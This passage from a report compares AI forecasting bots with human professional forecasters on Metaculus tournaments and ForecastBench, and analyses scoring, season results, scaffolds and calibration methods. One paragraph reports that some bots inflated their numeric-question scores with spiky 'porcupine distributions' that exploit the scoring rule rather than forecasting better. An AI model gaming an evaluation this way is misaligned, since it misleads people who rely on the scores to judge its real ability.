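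Iowa, Ohio and Michigan account for about 0.011 of the superforecasters' 0.015 lead over Polymarket. In each state, the superforecasters gave the Democrat a chance 9 to 11 percentage points higher than Polymarket did, and the Democrat won. They could have made three good judgments about separate states, or one correct judgment that the Democrats would do better nationally than traders expected. In the second case, the result is closer to evidence from one question than from sixteen.

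### The round planned for fall 2026

When it announced parity, the Forecasting Research Institute also said it would collect new superforecaster predictions in fall 2026. No results were known as of early December. In November, after talking to people at the institute, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions. For ForecastBench, he still cited the July announcement as evidence.

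A new round would let superforecasters and current systems answer the same questions for the first time since 2024, so comparing them would no longer require statistically linking different question sets. Good Judgment fears that the new comparison would also go out of date, and would prefer a continuing competition with several question formats, in which forecasters update their predictions.

The size of the new round matters as much as its date. The superforecasters answered 90 market questions in July 2024, and 57 of them had resolved two years later. Another round of that size would soon show how the models compare with superforecasters on dataset questions, where the models already seem to be level or ahead. On market questions, it would probably not show a statistically significant difference for some time, even if one group is better.

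## Language models against professional forecasters in Metaculus tournaments

Metaculus collects new human forecasts each season, while ForecastBench's superforecaster answers all date from July 2024. In FutureEval, Metaculus's main bot tournament, AI systems and ten pro forecasters answer some of the same questions at the same time. People wrote most of the questions, so the tournament is also a check on tests with software-written questions. If models matched good forecasters only on questions generated from templates or by other models, they should fall behind here. The main limitation is that each season has only about 100 shared questions.

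### How a season works

Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the season that ran from 7 January to 15 April 2026, with 173 bots and 327 questions. A new question opened every two hours, and the bots had 90 minutes to answer it. Metaculus drew 100 of the questions at random for the Pros, subject to some scheduling constraints, and gave them three days for each. The bots forecast during the last 90 minutes of those three days.

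The Pros could read each other's forecasts and discuss them, but the bots couldn't see the forecasts or the discussion. Both Pros and bots could look for forecasts on similar Metaculus questions or on prediction markets. Seven of the 19 developers Metaculus surveyed after the second-quarter 2025 season said their bots did this.

The main result compares a team of all ten Pros with a team of ten bots. The bots chosen are those with the highest total scores on the questions that the Pros did not answer, so a bot can't get onto the team through luck on the shared questions. On yes/no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' probabilities. On multiple-choice questions, it is the median for each option, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 100%. On numeric questions, each forecaster submits a whole probability curve, and Metaculus averages the curves.

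Metaculus dropped 30 of the 327 questions (9%) because they were annulled or had resolution problems. By comparison, an estimated 3.9% of FutureSearch's machine-written questions needed annulment. Only one of the 30 dropped questions was among the Pros' 100, though a random draw would have included about nine. Chance would almost never produce such an uneven split, so Metaculus probably chose or checked the Pros' questions more carefully.

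### What a score of −20 means

The head-to-head score is a peer score with only two participants. For yes/no and multiple-choice questions, it is

100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

where both probabilities are for the outcome that happened. Suppose the bots give an event 60% and the Pros give it 75%. If it happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.60 / 0.75) = −22. If it doesn't, they score 100 × ln(0.40 / 0.25) = +47.

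Averaging the logarithms of the ratios gives the logarithm of their geometric average. In the second quarter of 2025 the bot team averaged −20.03, and e^(−0.2003) is 0.82, so the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 82% of the probability that the Pros gave it. The ratio on a single question can be far from this. For example, a bot team that gave the outcome half the Pros' probability on one question and 1.34 times the Pros' probability on another would also average about −20.

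Numeric questions complicate this translation. An exact value such as $4.103 for a gallon of gasoline has almost no probability of its own, so the score uses the height of the forecaster's curve at the outcome. Metaculus keeps these heights between 0.01 and about 35. With the formula above, the largest possible score would be 100 × ln(35 / 0.01), or 816, but the *Scores FAQ* lists a maximum of 408. Metaculus must therefore halve the scores on numeric questions, although the FAQ doesn't mention this, and the formula becomes

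50 × ln(height of the bots' curve / height of the Pros' curve)

If the head-to-head scores follow the same rule, the 82% makes the bots look slightly better than they were. Undoing the halving for the 21 numeric questions, out of 93 shared questions that season, gives about 78%.

### Six seasons

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval | Bots on the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 9 |
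| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 10 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 10 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 10 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 | 10 |

Wilson published the summer result on 1 December 2026 with a two-sided p-value of 0.935, which implies the interval in the last row.

The first four seasons aren't fully comparable. Metaculus' *Can AI Outpredict Humans* explains that the first season's team had nine bots because that size had done best on the bot-only questions. The next season's team, chosen the same way, was a single bot. Metaculus' *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results* notes that the tournament had only yes/no questions until 2025.

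The gap between bots and Pros seemed to widen during that first year, but the intervals are so wide that the gap could have been about −15 throughout. The bots were probably still improving, since a simple GPT-4o bot that Metaculus kept entering with only small changes fell from 4th place out of 55 to 82nd out of 96 as stronger bots joined. Metaculus suggests that the Pros stayed ahead because the new multiple-choice and numeric questions were hard for bots and because the Pros were improving too. The Pros said that learning to work as a team had helped them more than AI tools had. Such changes in the Pros' performance are a good reason to collect human forecasts every season.

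Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the gap shrank by almost 19 points, about four times the standard error of the difference, so the change is very unlikely to be due to chance. The mix of questions doesn't explain it either. Spring had fewer multiple-choice questions, which had been the bots' worst type, but with spring's mix the 2025 score would still have been about −18.7. The series has no result for fall 2025, so it doesn't show whether the improvement was sudden or gradual.

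The spring and summer results are better evidence that the bots and Pros were nearly equal than a high p-value alone would be. Pooling them gives the bots an average score of −1.0, with a 95% interval from about −4.1 to 2.1. This interval means that, on average, the bot teams assigned the actual outcomes between 96% and 102% of the probability that the Pros did (ignoring the halving of numeric scores). It rules out a gap like the one from 2025. The true interval should be somewhat wider, because the calculation treats all the questions as independent.

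One hundred questions give a more precise result here than in most comparisons because both sides answered the same ones. The two teams' forecasts have also become more alike, and the standard deviation of the head-to-head score on a single question fell from about 42 points in the second quarter of 2025 to 18 in spring 2026. At a standard deviation of 18, 100 questions would detect a gap of five points 80% of the time. Detecting a gap of 1.25 points would take over 1,600 questions, or more than five years at three seasons a year.

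One team can win most of the questions even when the average score is near zero. The Pros beat the bots on 64% of the spring questions, which would happen only about one time in 100 if each team were equally likely to win each question. But the bots won many of their questions by larger margins. This could happen if the Pros' forecasts were more confident. If the Pros forecast 95% and the bots forecast 90%, the Pros gain 5 points when the event happens and lose 69 when it doesn't. If such events happened 93% of the time, the Pros would win 93 of every 100 questions, but the average score would be about zero.

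The results agree with the Forecasting Research Institute's claim of likely parity on ForecastBench, and they don't depend on linking forecasts from different years. But they share one of that claim's limits, because Metaculus's questions are all short-term, as Good Judgment points out. The spring questions had all resolved by the end of May.

### Single Pros, single bots and crowds of bots

Metaculus also ranks the Pros and the bots individually on the shared questions. In the second quarter of 2025, the ten Pros took the first ten places. In spring 2026 they took nine of the top ten, and a bot called GreeneiBot2 came tenth. Wilson reports that by summer the Pros held the top four places and six of the top ten.

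It may seem odd that nine Pros could beat every bot in a season when the two teams were nearly level. One reason is that each Pro could see what the other nine thought before the question closed. A Pro's own forecast is therefore already partly a team forecast, whereas each bot worked alone. The ranking also adds up scores, so it penalises missed questions. A bot called Preseen-Chestnut answered only 71 of the 99 and came 15th, but its average score was higher than those of six of the Pros. (Its interval was very wide, from 11 to 35 points.)

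The Pros' forecasts were already combined, and combining the bots' forecasts improved their scores too. Against the Pro team in spring, the best single bot scored −4.51, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. The results were too noisy for Metaculus to tell which of those team sizes was best.

Adding still more bots made the team worse. In spring, performance began to fall beyond ten members and levelled off at around 50. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, compared with −0.26 for the top ten. Taking the median cancels errors that point in different directions, but a large field contains many weak bots that tend to make the same mistakes. In spring, for example, Metaculus had entered 65 bots that all used the same prompt with different models or search tools.

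The improvement since 2025 appears in all three types of question:

| Question type | Bot team's score, Q2 2025 | Bot team's score, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | −14.8 | −2.5 |
| Multiple choice | −32.9 | −5.0 |
| Numeric | −23.2 | +3.5 |

The differences between question types are uncertain. Only nine of the 99 spring questions were multiple-choice, and Metaculus advises against giving these comparisons much weight. But the result on numeric questions matters for the overall score. If Metaculus halves numeric scores, counting them in full would raise the bots' spring average from −1.25 to about −0.4.

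Some bots also found a way to raise their scores on numeric questions without forecasting better. If the answer has to be a whole number, such as how many aircraft Airbus delivers in a month, a bot can put all its probability on whole numbers and none on the values in between. Metaculus calls this spiky curve a "porcupine distribution". The curve is much higher at the outcome, which earns a higher score. Bots submit their curves through software, but people have to draw theirs on a screen, so the Pros can't easily do the same. When Metaculus discovers such a question, it changes the question to a type that gives each whole number its own probability.

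### What made the bots better

Newer models made the most difference at first. Metaculus measures the effect of the model by running its own simple bots. Each searches for news, answers the same prompt of about 30 lines five times, and submits a combination of the five forecasts. In the second quarter of 2025, the bot using OpenAI's o3 came second out of 96. Most developers had built more elaborate bots around weaker models, partly because o3 was expensive.

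In spring 2026 the best of these simple bots used GPT-5.1 with a high reasoning setting. It averaged 11.3 points against the other Metaculus bots, compared with 4.6 for the same model at its standard setting. Metaculus tested eight such pairs, and the version that reasoned more scored higher in all of them. Newer models didn't always do better. GPT-5.2 scored 8.6, about the same as the older o3 at 8.5. The intervals for all of these scores overlap.

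Metaculus' *FutureEval Forecasting Bot Maker Survey* concluded from the fall 2025 season that the scaffold (the program around the model) began to matter more once most developers had switched to the leading models. That season's top five bots beat plain bots using the same models by 5 to 11 points per question. Plain models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so Metaculus estimated that a good scaffold improved scores by as much as about nine months of progress in models.

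That estimate is probably too high for a typical scaffold, because it counts the top five bots' luck as part of the scaffold's value. But scaffolds may have improved since then. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* used the nine months to estimate that the best bots were at about 31 points, compared with 36 for the top Pros, and would catch up in about six months. It added that several people in the field thought this understated the bots' progress. By November, Alexander estimated that plain models were only about six months behind specialised forecasting systems.

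The ranking of Metaculus's own bots also suggests that scaffolds help. The best of these simple bots fell from second place in mid-2025 to 14th of 134 in the fall and 18th of 173 in spring 2026. But some of the top developers' lead in the spring could have come from newer models. Developers could change their bots during the season, while Metaculus kept its own fixed. Nine of the ten highest-placed developers who answered the spring survey used GPT-5.4, a newer model than the one in Metaculus's best bot.

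Repeated search is one of the more promising parts of a scaffold. A simple bot forecasts from the results of a single search, while one that searches repeatedly can identify what is missing from the first results and look for it. In fall 2025, a Metaculus bot that searched this way came tenth, four places above the best Metaculus bot that didn't. GreeneiBot2, which won the spring bot tournament, runs several research processes for each question and takes screenshots of the pages that will decide the answer. According to its developer, it then combines several forecasts.

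The choice of search provider seems to matter less. Eleven of Metaculus's spring bots used the model DeepSeek-R1 with different search setups. The best two, which used Perplexity's Sonar Pro and AskNews, averaged 3.5 and 3.2 points, and the intervals were much too wide to show which was better.

Recalibration corrects a bot's probabilities after it has made them. The usual method, called Platt scaling, converts each probability p to log-odds and fits a straight line to past results:

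ln(q / (1 − q)) = a + b × ln(p / (1 − p))

Here q is the corrected probability. If a is 0 and b is 0.8, a 95% forecast becomes 91% and a 5% forecast becomes 9%. A value of b above 1 makes forecasts more extreme, and a nonzero value of a shifts them all towards yes or no. When Metaculus applied the method to bot forecasts from the first half of 2025, the average Brier score improved by 0.016 on yes/no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice questions.

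A gain of 0.016 from a simple formula is large compared with the gaps between leading models, but it may not last. The share of the tournament's yes/no questions that resolved yes was 20% in the second quarter of 2025 and 33% in spring 2026. A correction fitted to the earlier season to shift forecasts towards no could have made them worse in the later one. Developers who answered the spring survey disagreed about whether such corrections help.

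Many developers also cap their forecasts, for example at 98%. A forecast of 98% scores 1.9 points lower than one of 99.9% if the event happens, and 300 points higher if it doesn't. Among the prize winners of fall 2025, those who used caps tended to score higher. A cap would lower a perfectly calibrated forecaster's average score, but it can greatly improve the score of a bot that occasionally misreads a question.

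Surveys are weak evidence about any of these methods because developers who use one good technique probably use others. In spring, Metaculus tested 33 features of the bots and found none that correlated significantly with score after correcting for the number of tests. The use of GPT-5.4 had the strongest correlation, at 0.42.

In a survey of bot developers from the second quarter of 2025, those who said they tested their bots by creating and resolving their own questions scored 2,216 points higher on average than those who didn't (95% interval 912 to 3,519). The winning bot scored about 5,900 points. Metaculus later learned that at least one participant had thought the survey item included existing Metaculus questions from outside the tournament. With only 19 responses, a few such misreadings could change the result completely.

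MiniBench should offer better evidence. In one Metaculus survey, 54% of participants found MiniBench useful for improving their bots. Yet there seems to be no published study of whether a high rank in MiniBench predicts a high rank in FutureEval. Someone could check this by matching bots that appear on both leaderboards and pooling several MiniBench rounds.

### The Metaculus Cup

Bots also compete against the public in the Metaculus Cup, a contest held three times a year with about $5,000 in prizes. In summer 2025 a bot from the startup Mantic came eighth out of 549 entrants, the first time a bot had reached the top ten. Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *Computers Are Beating Humans at Predicting Future Outcomes* (2025) quotes a press report in which Metaculus's Ben Wilson advised caution because the contest had only 60 questions and most entrants were amateurs.

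Bots placed higher in 2026. De Neufville reports that Preseen, a company he works with, came third in the spring Cup. On 20 August, with the summer Cup still running, bots held five of the top ten places, including first. Alexander cites the Cup alongside ForecastBench as evidence that AI has caught up with top humans, and links to a September article in *The Economist*. De Neufville is more careful and compares these results to exhibition matches. The fall Cup runs until 1 January 2027, so it has no final result yet.

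A bot's rank in the Cup partly reflects how many questions it answers, because the ranking adds up points. Many people answer only a few questions, so a bot that answers all of them has an advantage over these people even if its forecasts are no better. In the spring Cup, one of Metaculus's simple bots ranked 33rd against 1,130 people, which would put it in the top 3%. Among the 54 who had forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions, it also ranked 33rd, below the middle.

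Luck also accounts for much of the order at the top. On 20 August the leading bot, laertes, had 661 points, and Mantic's bot was fifth with 533. If two equally good entrants' scores differed from question to question by as much as the bot and Pro teams' scores did in spring, the difference between their totals over 60 questions would have a standard deviation of about 140 points, more than the gap between first and fifth place. The real figure could be lower, because the Cup averages each forecast's score over the time a question is open, or higher, because individuals are more erratic than teams.

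High finishes by several different bots in successive seasons are better evidence than any single placing. But the Cup still can't replace the comparison with Pros, because a bot can win it without facing the strongest human competition. Some of the best human forecasters may not enter, and some who do may lack the time to update every forecast.
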